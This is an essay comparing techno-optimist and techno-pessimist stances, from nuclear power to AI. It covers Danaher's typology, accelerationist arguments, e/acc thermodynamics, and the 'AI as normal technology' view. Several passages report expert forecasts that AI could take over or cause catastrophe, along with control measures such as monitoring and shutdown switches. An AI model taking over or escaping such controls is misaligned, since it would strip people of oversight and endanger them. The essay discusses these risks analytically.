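# Optimism and pessimism about technology as stances toward risk, from nuclear power to AI

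## What optimism and pessimism about technology are

Techno-optimism is the stance that technology plays a key part in making the good prevail over the bad. Techno-pessimism is the stance that technology, as people actually develop and use it, tends to make the bad prevail or leaves it prevailing. People often carry these stances from one technology to the next. Many people who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite the history of nuclear power. Some remember nuclear power as a clean energy source held back by exaggerated fear, and others remember it as a warning about dangers that experts played down.

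In 2019, a journalist asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, what anyone could do about climate change. Bezos answered that with enough ingenuity and determination, "you can invent your way out of any box." In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher treats this remark as a classic example of optimism about technology. He adds that such views are common in industry and government, while many academics dismiss them as a kind of faith. Danaher tries to work out which versions of techno-optimism a reasonable person could defend.

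### Stances and forecasts

Danaher takes the idea of a stance from *What Pessimism Is*, by the philosopher Paul Prescott (2012). Prescott borrows the term from Bas van Fraassen and uses it to mean a compound of attitudes, commitments and intentions. A stance usually includes beliefs, and the pessimist's central belief is that the bad prevails over the good. A stance is also something like a policy, which a person adopts and keeps to. Prescott adds that pessimists must care about what they expect to lose. David Hume, for instance, reasoned his way to bleak conclusions about human knowledge, but after dinner and backgammon with friends, he found those conclusions cold and strained. On Prescott's reading, Hume was a pessimist only when his conclusions felt like a loss.

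A forecast is just a claim about what will happen. Two engineers may both put the chance of a serious reactor accident in the next decade at 1 percent but disagree about whether that is a reason to build or to stop. They may still disagree if new evidence lowers both their estimates to half a percent.

Some philosophers treat pessimism simply as a judgment. Cardiff University's *Being pluralistic about philosophical pessimism part 1*, for example, presents it as the judgment that the human condition has entrenched features hostile to deep human goods. That may be enough for a general philosophy of life, but Prescott's broader notion fits disputes about technology better, because the participants bring more than judgments to them. Johanna Ahola-Launonen, who studies technological hopes and fears, argues in Aalto University's *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political*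 that optimists and pessimists alike combine evidence with emotions and values. Ahola-Launonen also thinks that audiences often assume from the start that the optimist is the rational party.

Pessimism differs from fatalism and cynicism, though it is easily confused with them. Fatalism is the view that the future is fixed whatever people do. A fatalist who expects a good future can be cheerful, and a pessimist can believe that people could still avert the bad outcome but probably will not. Cynicism, in Prescott's sense, is the view that human beings are essentially corrupt or bad. A pessimist need not think so, since decent people can live in bad circumstances. Danaher points out that optimism is also compatible with both views, since some enthusiasts think that people are hopelessly flawed but that unstoppable technical improvement will rescue them. A pessimist need not believe in decline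 either, and may think that things are bad and will stay that way.

### Whether improvement is enough

On Danaher's "preponderance view", an optimist believes that the good outweighs the bad, or that it will. On a rival definition, an optimist need only think that technology makes things better than they were or would otherwise have been.

Danaher tests the improvement view with an example. Suppose the world is bad on balance, and the only future change is that each person gets one extra ice cream a week. That future is slightly better than the present, so on the improvement view anyone who expects it is an optimist. This seems wrong, because the person still expects to live in a bad world. On the preponderance view, the same person is a pessimist. A defender of the improvement view could require a substantial improvement, but would then have to say whether that means ten times better or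 a hundred. Danaher thinks the least arbitrary answer is an improvement large enough to make the world good on balance, which brings back the preponderance view.

Another philosopher, replying in the same journal, objected that the threshold is irrelevant. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, whatever they think about the total balance of good and bad. The philosopher argued that the practical purpose of the inquiry is to decide whether to welcome, restrain or stop a technology, which requires knowing only whether its arrival would be preferable to the status quo.

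The reply also builds risk into the improvement view. In this refined version, an optimist about a technology finds the whole range of its possible effects favorable, taking into account how probable each one is. Someone who believes a technology has an 80 percent chance of a net benefit and a 20 percent chance of ending humanity expects a good result but is still a pessimist about the technology. Simple averaging is one way to explain this, though the reply does not rely on it. The benefit times 0.8 exceeds the loss times 0.2 only if the benefit is worth more than a quarter of everything that extinction would destroy.

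A machine that supplied one ice cream a week at no risk would be worth having, so optimism about it would be correct, if not very interesting. The example therefore counts against the improvement view as a description of someone's whole outlook, but not as a test for a single invention. Danaher's definition is better for describing a lasting stance toward technology and the world, while the refined improvement view is more useful for deciding whether to build a particular reactor or AI system.

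Optimism also varies in strength. Danaher illustrates this with three grades, which differ in how far the good prevails, how certain that outcome is, and what technology contributes to it.

| Techno-optimism | How far the good prevails | How certain this is | Role of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | Necessary, and sufficient by itself |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | Important |
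| Weak | By a small margin | Possible | Important but not decisive |

A person's optimism can differ between the columns. Someone who thinks a wonderful future is possible without thinking it likely is strongly optimistic in the first column and weakly optimistic in the second.

Optimists also differ in whether they are optimistic about the present or the future. Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Danaher's main example of optimism about the present, collects evidence that life expectancy, child mortality, poverty and much else have improved over the past 250 to 300 years. Such optimists are often conservative about the future because they regard these gains as fragile. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging, tend to be more hopeful about the future, and many find the present human condition miserable.

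### The four premises

Danaher argues that techno-optimists must supply four premises, however strong or weak their claim is. Vaccines, though not Danaher's own example, are a simple case if one looks only at childhood disease.

- Facts: where most children receive vaccines, few die of diseases such as measles, and smallpox no longer circulates anywhere.
- Values: a long and healthy life is good, while early death, disability and side effects are bad.
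- Evaluation: by those values, the good prevails over the bad in these children's health.
- Technology: vaccines play a key part in that result.

Each premise can be challenged in a different way. Epidemiologists can check the facts. A parent who ranks freedom from medical intervention above health will reject the values, and one who shares the values may still dispute the evaluation by giving more weight to rare side effects. A historian who credits clean water and better food disputes the technology premise. The argument holds up well here, but its conclusion covers only vaccines. Techno-optimism as Danaher defines it concerns the totality of technology, including weapons, and nobody can list the facts about that as neatly. A pessimist can use the same template with the bad in place of the good, and faces the same difficulty.

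### Five objections and a modest reply

Danaher considers objections to different premises of the optimist's argument. Critics who raise the values critique disagree with optimists about what makes a life good. More income and choice will not impress a critic who thinks a simple life is better. Optimists can answer with what Danaher calls "pluralistic overwhelm", which means showing gains in so many values that every critic finds their own among them. That works only if the list of gains is complete. A critic who cares most about something that has worsened, such as the survival of wild species, can accept every gain on Pinker's list and remain unconvinced.

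A second objection, the treadmill critique, comes from psychology. People get used to improvements and start to want more, so their satisfaction returns to its earlier level. Danaher replies that this is true of little besides felt satisfaction. A child who survives measles season, for example, does not lose that benefit by getting used to it. Some transhumanists add that technology might one day raise the level of happiness people return to.

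The unsustainability critique is harder to dismiss. Its environmental form is that growth uses up finite resources and must eventually reverse. Optimists point to falling use of materials per product: an aluminum drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics answer that use per product is the wrong measure, since total resource consumption has kept rising, along with carbon emissions. Danaher lists further replies: technology could serve an economy that does not grow, new ideas can replace one resource with another, and space contains more resources. But he leaves the question to be settled case by case. A cosmic form of the objection is that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, and the only answer offered is a speculative one about escape into other universes.

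Danaher largely accepts the insufficiency critique. Material inventions do not appear by themselves, and people can use them for good or ill. Few would call the nuclear bomb a cause for optimism. A society with a good future therefore needs institutions that generate ideas, select the beneficial ones and turn them into working devices. Markets select for profit and democracies for popularity, and neither guarantees a good result. Danaher still insists that ideas change little without machines, so any plausible techno-optimism needs both the right tools and the right institutions. This concession means that the case for optimism about a technology rests partly on who will control it and under what rules.

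Danaher takes the irrationality critique to be the most serious of the five and "in a sense, unassailable". Nobody can reliably predict technology more than a few years ahead. Past progress has come in bursts, often by luck, so projecting a steady trend into the future proves little. One answer is to hope only to preserve what people already have. Another is that the objection also applies to pessimism, because a confident pessimist about the distant future has no better evidence than a confident optimist.

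Danaher's last answer is a modest, agency-based optimism, which consists of four claims:

1. It is reasonable to believe that technology can possibly, perhaps probably, play a key role in making the good prevail.
2. Whether this happens depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together.
3. Believing that they can succeed makes them more likely to act, and so more likely to succeed.
4. People should therefore cultivate the belief and act on it.

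The support for the third claim comes from psychological studies of individuals. People with positive beliefs about their ability to affect events tended, for example, to do better in romantic relationships and to cope better with HIV or breast cancer. Applying these findings to whole societies is a large extrapolation. A patient who feels in control may take better care of their health, whereas a government that feels in control of a dangerous industry may inspect it less often. Danaher avoids part of this problem by rejecting the belief that all will be well without effort. The resulting position allows considerable restraint, since deciding to regulate a technology, or even to give it up, is also an exercise of collective agency. *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism* (Danaher 2023) goes further, advising transhumanists to embrace utopianism as well.

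### Power, outcome and caution

People arguing about a new technology such as AI often conflate three questions: how powerful it will become, whether the result will be good, and how cautious people should be. Someone can be called an optimist or a pessimist for their answer to any of them.

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political theorists Fisher and Severini classify participants in the AI debate only by how powerful they expect AI to become. "Transformationalists" expect AI to reach artificial general intelligence, matching or surpassing people across a range of tasks, and so to change society profoundly. "Skeptics" doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says humanity is destined to merge its intelligence with that of machines, is a strong transformationalist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks superintelligence is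 likely but not guaranteed, is a weak one. Among the skeptics, the forecaster Theodore Modis accepts long-range prediction but expects growth to level off, while the economist Daron Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. Leveling off is no easier to predict than endless growth. In 2005, for example, Modis expected internet use to settle at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

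Kurzweil and Bostrom belong to the same camp, even though Kurzweil welcomes the change and Bostrom wrote an influential book on how superintelligent machines might threaten humanity. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) gives a starker example, pairing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with the investor Marc Andreessen. The institute, a nonprofit, wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly to prevent human extinction. Andreessen, who wrote a techno-optimist manifesto, sees regulation and stagnation as the enemy. Both treat AI as enormously powerful, so on that point they are closer to each other than to a skeptic who regards AI as one more useful product. This is why Fisher and Severini describe the question of power as "analytically prior" to the question of benefit or harm.

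Much of the argument about outcomes concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes futures in which people survive without control over their own affairs, described as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a survey question quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Experts can expect a more powerful technology to be riskier and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10 percent if progress is rapid and AI comes to match or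 surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

People who disagree about existential risk from AI disagree mostly about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared thousands of pairs of conflicting arguments. Of the root disagreements on existential risk, 40 percent were about cause and effect, 26 percent were about forecasts, and 11 percent were about values. In Danaher's terms, people mainly dispute the premises about future facts and the role of technology. On AI companions, however, a third of the disagreements were about values. Speakers left many of their values unstated, so the models had to infer them, and the count covers only what guests argued in public.

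Predicting whether a technology will turn out well does not settle how careful to be with it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 68.3 percent thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48.4 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Whether a chance of that size justifies strict limits depends partly on what people would lose by waiting, whether they could correct early mistakes and whether the limits would work.

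One response to technological risk is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a possible serious harm before there is proof of it. The versions differ in how serious the harm must be and how much evidence they require. Someone can apply such a rule to AI, reject it for nuclear power and still be optimistic about technology as a whole.

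## The case for building faster

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological development, including AI, and free it from most restraint. Its best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In it, he calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral." Much of his argument is older. The economist Julian Simon defended human ingenuity against predictions of scarcity, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks makes societies safer. The policy analyst Adam Thierer drew on Wildavsky to defend "permissionless innovation," the policy of letting people try new technologies by default and dealing with problems as they arise.

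Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Technology has made human life much better.
2. Delaying a useful technology harms people, and almost nobody counts them.
3. People find and fix most dangers by using a technology, because regulators cannot foresee them.
4. So those who want to slow a technology down should have to prove that it is dangerous. Its makers should not have to prove that it is safe.

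### Progress and its averages

Andreessen reasons that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, he argues, so only technology can keep growth going forever. He credits high-yield crops with ending starvation and vaccines with ending pandemics, and he concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates.

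Simon argued that when a resource runs short, its price rises, and the high price rewards anyone who finds a new deposit, a substitute or a way to use less. More people means more minds working on the problem, which is why Simon called people "the ultimate resource." Andreessen uses the same phrase and thinks the world could easily support 50 billion people.

In 1980 Simon bet on this idea against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to exhaust the Earth's resources. They chose $1,000 worth of five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, but the price fell, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

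The famous bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich is weak evidence. Metal prices swing widely, and Ehrlich would have won if the bet had started in many other years of the twentieth century. Metals also have owners, who charge more when supplies run low, whereas nobody owns the atmosphere, so no price rises when a factory pollutes it.

This is a problem for Andreessen's account of markets, in which a trade happens only if buyer and seller both benefit, because the smoke may fall on a third person. One reply is that the neighbors can sue. Wildavsky wanted courts to match the remedy to the harm in each case, after the fact, and he complained that American liability law had become a kind of advance regulation. The sociologist James Short answers in a review essay, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), that lawsuits have not been effective in deterring companies from causing injuries that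 take years to appear. A worker who develops cancer 30 years after an exposure may find that the company no longer exists.

Wildavsky observed that society keeps getting safer even though new hazards keep arriving, and he inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far. Many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and part of the gain in health came from governments that monitored diseases and acted early. Past averages are also weak evidence about rare disasters. A hypothetical technology that saves 10,000 lives every year but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths a year, ten times what it saves. Yet a century would have about a 90 percent chance of passing without the disaster, and historians would then credit the technology with a million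 lives saved and no deaths.

Accelerationists can reply that standing still also carries a risk of rare disasters. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, illustrates this with two imaginary Earths. One keeps advancing, while the other puts a world government in charge of AI and stagnates. When an asteroid approaches, only the advancing Earth can deflect it. This is a fair reason to count the dangers of stagnation, but it does not show that they are larger than the dangers of building faster. Large asteroid strikes are extremely rare, so a ten-year delay would add very little to that risk.

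### The people nobody counts

An official who approves a drug that kills people will face grieving families and perhaps a public inquiry. If the same official delays a drug that would have saved as many, the families usually never learn that it could have prevented the deaths. The nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat called this the difference between the seen and the unseen. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview with the writer James Pethokoukis, Andreessen applies the idea to the millions of people who die each year from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned in their homes. He blames their deaths on the failure to spread modern energy.

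Andreessen also sees a slowdown in productivity, which he says grew about twice as fast before the late 1960s as it has since. Products from lightly regulated industries, such as electronics, got cheaper, while health care, education and housing got more expensive. Regulation may explain some of this. Another explanation is that teaching and nursing take up people's time, and wages in those jobs have to keep up with wages in industries where machines do more each year, so costs would rise even in a lightly regulated school.

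A vaccine makes it possible to put a number on a delay. Pfizer and BioNTech asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize their COVID-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020, and the agency did so on December 11, 21 days later. That winter, at the peak, COVID-19 killed roughly 3,000 Americans a day. Suppose that the vaccine prevents 90 percent of deaths among those who take it, and that the wait held back protection for everyone at risk:

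21 days × 3,000 deaths a day × 0.9 ≈ 57,000 deaths

There were nowhere near enough doses for everyone, though. The first shipments came to about 3 million. Suppose instead that only those doses could have gone out three weeks earlier, all of them to people over 65, and that factories set the pace afterward. The United States had about 54 million people over 65, and they made up about 80 percent of the deaths, which is 2,400 a day, or 44 a day for every million of them:

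3 million people × 44 deaths a day per million × 21 days × 0.9 ≈ 2,500 deaths

The second estimate is less than a twentieth of the first because the assumption about supply differs, though the vaccine, the disease and the length of the delay are the same. The second figure would be larger if the early doses had all gone to nursing homes, where the risk was much higher, and smaller if they had gone to young hospital staff.

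Both sums also assume that the review achieved nothing. Suppose 100 million people were going to take the vaccine and a hidden flaw would kill 1 in 1,000 of them, or 100,000 people. Three weeks of review would then be worth the wait if it had more than a 2.5 percent chance of catching such a flaw, using the low estimate, or more than a 57 percent chance, using the high one. The chance was very small in this case because about 20,000 people had already received the vaccine in a trial, and a flaw that deadly would probably have killed around 20 of them. Haste was reasonable largely because a big, careful trial had come first. A product without such a trial could need a longer wait even if delay would cause as many deaths.

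### Whether slowing AI is a form of murder

Andreessen believes that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He writes that any slowing of AI will therefore cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder." When Pethokoukis asked him to defend the line, Andreessen said that people who die because medicine advanced too slowly matter as much as people who die from gunshots.

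Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Andreessen could answer that a government that restricts AI goes beyond failing to save people, because it stops others from saving them. A man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns bears much of the blame, and he is a murderer if he wants the swimmer to die.

The comparison works only if the man knows that someone is drowning and that the lifeguard could reach them. Many of the cures expected from AI do not exist yet, and nobody knows which systems would produce them. A rule that limits the training of the largest new models would not have to stop a hospital from using a model that already reads scans well. The people who want to slow AI are also trying to prevent deaths, whereas murder normally involves an intention to kill or an extreme indifference to life. At most, Andreessen's argument shows that a needless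 delay can be a grave wrong.

The same accounting applies to deaths that speed might cause. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If unseen deaths count in full, a developer who takes that chance is responsible for those deaths too. Andreessen would deny that the chance is anywhere near 1 percent, and he lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a long campaign to demoralize society. But then he disagrees with his opponents about how likely a catastrophe is, and calling them murderers doesn't help settle that question.

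### Anticipation and resilience

The premise that people discover a technology's dangers by using it comes mainly from Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation, according to a passage quoted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), means that a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage, for example by banning a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and to recover from them. A country can anticipate floods by forbidding people to build near a river, or become resilient by training rescue crews and setting money aside for repairs. The crews and the money will also help in an earthquake that nobody predicted.

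Wildavsky gave three reasons for preferring resilience. The first is that nobody can be certain in advance what a new thing will do. The second is that the same things bring both safety and harm, so banning a dangerous drug also removes whatever good it did. The third is that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks, much as an economy adapts because individual firms try things and sometimes go bankrupt. Regulators who demand "trial without error" therefore block the way people learn what is dangerous. If people must know the result before they act, they can't act at all, and old hazards that a new technology might have reduced continue to do harm. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes many people making small forays into the unknown, with some coming to harm and society learning from what happens to them.

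An expensive safety rule can also cause deaths by making people poorer, because richer people can afford better food, safer homes and more visits to the doctor. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* credits Wildavsky with a minimum test for such rules, which is that they must save more people than they kill.

Wildavsky did accept anticipation in some circumstances. According to Short, the choice depends on how predictable a change is and how much people know about what to do.

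| | People know what to do | People do not know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| The change is predictable | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
| The change is unpredictable | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

The table does not include how bad the worst error could be. An equally unpredictable new kitchen appliance and new virus would both belong in the bottom row, though the appliance can burn down a house and the virus might kill millions. Trial and error works only when someone survives the error and can learn from it. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already described this exception in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, ten years before the book. They wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

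Some AI researchers think AI is such a case. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, argued in November 2026 that pressing ahead as fast as possible carries a 50 percent chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that AI could meaningfully threaten to take over within 6 to 12 months. One researcher's estimate cannot settle the matter, but even if the true chance of disaster were 5 percent, the lessons from a failed trial might come too late for anyone to use.

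An accelerationist can answer that this objection would justify stopping anything, since a determined pessimist can imagine a fatal outcome for any invention. But days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that it refuted his own thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All." He replied that accidents suggest that risk is part of life. That is true, but if an accident supports the thesis as well as a clean record does, neither tests it much.

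A better answer is to keep the trials small. Wildavsky wrote that people must sample the unknown "in small doses," and he valued backup systems only where one part can fail without bringing down the others. Applied to AI, his advice supports releasing modest systems early and watching them closely. It gives much less support to making a very large jump in ability, or to putting the same model in charge of every bank and power station at once.

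### Who has to prove what

Under Thierer's rule of permissionless innovation, people may experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that the result would be seriously harmful. The opposite rule, that inventors must prove safety first, can be impossible to satisfy. Econlib's *Risk and Safety* traces the popular "one in a million" limit on risk to the FDA, which wanted a number that was practically zero. The average person has about a one in a million chance of dying in any given hour. Wildavsky proposed judging by "net benefit" instead of "no harm."

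But a judgment of net benefit is no guide to what to do while the evidence is missing. Requiring proof of safety before anything starts would have kept many useful inventions off the market. But if nothing can be stopped without proof of danger, a harmful product can stay on sale until enough people have been injured to show up in the statistics. It seems more sensible to put the burden of proof on whichever side could make the worse mistake. That favors Thierer's position on a new photo app, because a bad app is easy to withdraw, but it favors caution with a microbe that can reproduce in the wild.

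The burden also affects who has a reason to look for danger. A company usually knows more about its product than anyone else, and under Thierer's rule it may profit from not investigating further. Investors who argue for speed are open to the same suspicion. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policy the number one threat to technology startups, and their firm makes its money by investing in startups. Strom-Olsen (2026), in *The Self-Interested Case for Techno-Optimism*, wryly notes how well the manifesto's plan to save the world matches a plan to make companies richer.

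In the manifesto, Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create and the rest goes to society. If that figure is right, a rule that costs investors a dollar costs everyone else about $49. But the 2 percent is an average over many innovations, so it is a poor guide to any particular one, especially one that harms people who never bought it.

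Showing that people have a motive for making an argument does not refute it, either. Regulators gain power from rules, and established companies may welcome rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Short doubts that the short-term interests of corporations, governments or unions lead to safety. Because all sides have interests at stake, there is good reason to want evidence from people who do not profit from the answer, and investors' lobbying on AI makes the need for it more pressing.

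### Effective accelerationism and the laws of physics

Effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc," is an online movement that began in 2022. Its name is a retort to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of effort into AI safety. Verdon, who founded e/acc, writes under the name Beff Jezos. Most accelerationists argue that growth is good for people, and Verdon adds that the laws of thermodynamics favor it.

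An early statement of the movement's ideas, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from "dissipative adaptation," the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter receiving a steady supply of energy may, under some conditions, rearrange itself in ways that absorb and release more of it. The notes then explain life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of capturing free energy, the energy available to do work. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that capture more of it, and that people should follow "the will of the universe" by helping the process along.

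The word "exponentially" comes from results such as the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, the theorem states that

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the entropy, roughly the disorder, that the process produces, and k is a constant of nature. Since k is tiny, the ratio is astronomically large for everyday events, which is why a broken egg never reassembles itself. But the formula compares a process with its own reverse. It does not compare two different futures, such as one in which civilization spreads through the galaxy and one in which it dies out. Producing entropy does not take intelligence either, since the Sun produces far more of it than all life on Earth. Nor does thermodynamics set the pace. By its laws a wooden house in air ought to burn, yet it can stand for centuries if nobody sets it alight.

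The notes also cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. Verdon uses it to argue against central control, which reduces variety. He repeated the argument in July 2026 on the Manifold podcast, hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. Hsu suggested that people worried about AI would accept as much variety as possible if they could keep the risk of a terrible outcome for humanity very low. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because preventing extreme bad outcomes also prevents the extreme events that bring breakthroughs. Drug trials are a counterexample, since they keep many dangerous compounds from the public and still let good new medicines through. Variety also helps a population only because the failures die and the others survive, and no other population would carry on if humanity died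 out.

Even if the physics were right, it would not show that anyone ought to speed up growth. That would be inferring what is good from what nature does, which philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. A reader of the notes illustrated it with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. According to a comment in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, members of the movement tend to reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if the outcome were certain, nobody would need a movement to bring it about. Verdon tells Hsu that people cannot stop progress, but then describes a world government that stifles it.

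Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" suggests a more careful version of the argument, that anyone who wants their civilization to last should help it grow because groups that don't grow lose out to groups that do. This version avoids the fallacy because it starts from a value, the wish to last. But its conclusion then depends on what a person wants to last. The notes express no particular allegiance to biological life, and in the interview Verdon says he is at peace with futures in which humans merge with machines or machines develop separately from them. Someone who wants human beings to survive has no reason to welcome every one of those futures, however much energy the machines capture.

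Verdon replies that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether a creature will persist, so it is better to aim at persistence directly and measure it in energy. But doctors have an excellent reason to give a dying patient morphine, even though it does nothing to help the patient persist.

Andreessen's firm re-released its 2023 discussion of the manifesto on January 1, 2026, as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Verdon now spends much of his time on a political argument that does not depend on thermodynamics. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, because a company or government far ahead of the rest could predict and dominate everyone else. Limiting AI worldwide would require a central authority, which would attract people who want power for its own sake. He therefore urges people to support open-source AI and more competing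 laboratories. Verdon also has a stake in this, since he left quantum computing to develop more energy-efficient hardware for AI. Still, people who fear AI have good reason to take the worry about concentrated power seriously. Spreading the technology protects against a tyrant, but it also gives more people the chance to make an irreversible mistake.

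## The case that AI is a manageable technology like others

Unlike Andreessen and Verdon, some optimists accept safety testing and regulation. They think AI can do serious harm but reject forecasts that it may wipe out humanity. The physicist David Deutsch argues generally that people can solve their problems. The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the reasoning behind the forecasts, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there should be time to deal with AI's dangers as they appear.

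### Deutsch's principle of optimism

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch states a principle of optimism: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He argues that people could make any change they might want, such as curing a disease or deflecting an asteroid, if they knew how, unless a law of nature forbids it. If something stayed out of reach however much people knew, that regularity would itself be a law of nature. No known law forbids a cure for cancer or a safe AI system, so by this argument the obstacle to each is a lack of knowledge.

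The principle can be true even if that knowledge takes centuries to find. Smallpox was always preventable in Deutsch's sense, yet it killed people for many centuries before Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. Deutsch accepts this, holding that problems are inevitable as well as soluble and that past civilizations died because they lacked knowledge they could have acquired. Someone who fears AI can therefore agree with the principle and still want to slow AI development, to give people time to learn how to control it. Deutsch, who calls the precautionary principle a form of "blind pessimism," would answer that nobody can foresee which field will produce a crucial discovery, so slowing one down may delay knowledge that would have saved people.

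Deutsch also doubts that a machine could think in a fundamentally better way than people do. He calls humans "universal explainers," able to understand anything that any mind can, given enough time and memory. In his view, a machine with the same ability would be a person, and its only advantages would be speed and memory, which humans could also get from computers. But speed alone could matter a great deal, since a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

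### Pinker's case in 2018

Pinker takes up Deutsch's view in *Enlightenment Now*. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a discussion of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his claim that there is "no limit to the betterments we can attain" if people keep applying knowledge. In his chapter on existential threats, Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, and treat intelligence as a magic power that can solve any problem without experiments. He adds that the scenarios are self-contradictory, because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and a machine that can outwit everyone but misunderstands a simple instruction.

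Critics replied that Pinker's charts of progress have little bearing on such a threat. *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter*, a LessWrong forum essay, argues that the period with the lowest rates of violence may also have the greatest potential for global catastrophe. Deaths from war can fall for decades while arsenals capable of killing billions remain in their silos.

### AI as a normal technology

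Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on long-run trends. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but did so over decades and under human control. They separate four stages that people often run together:

1. Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as better language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into useful products.
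3. Adoption: people and organizations start to use the products.
4. Diffusion: workplaces, laws and institutions change to make full use of them.

News about AI mostly concerns the first two stages, but AI's effects on society depend on the last two. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity. At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. Big savings came only after they rearranged the building around many small motors and retrained their workers.

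Uses of AI where errors can cause serious harm tend to spread even more slowly. Hospitals in the United States bought a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like that make other hospitals more careful. Even when adoption is fast, it can be shallow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

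Slow adoption makes AI safer because a company that wants an AI system to run something important first has to try it on something small. When the system fails there, the harm is survivable. Courts, insurers and regulators react, and the next system has to meet a higher standard. This is Wildavsky's trial and error, with institutions making the corrections. In October 2023, for example, a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner later gave up on robotaxis, while its more careful rival Waymo expanded.

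Because Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect every AI system to have the right goals, they would limit what each one can access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off, as engineers already do with other unreliable components. In policy, they favor measures that build resilience, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a single failure would then affect everyone.

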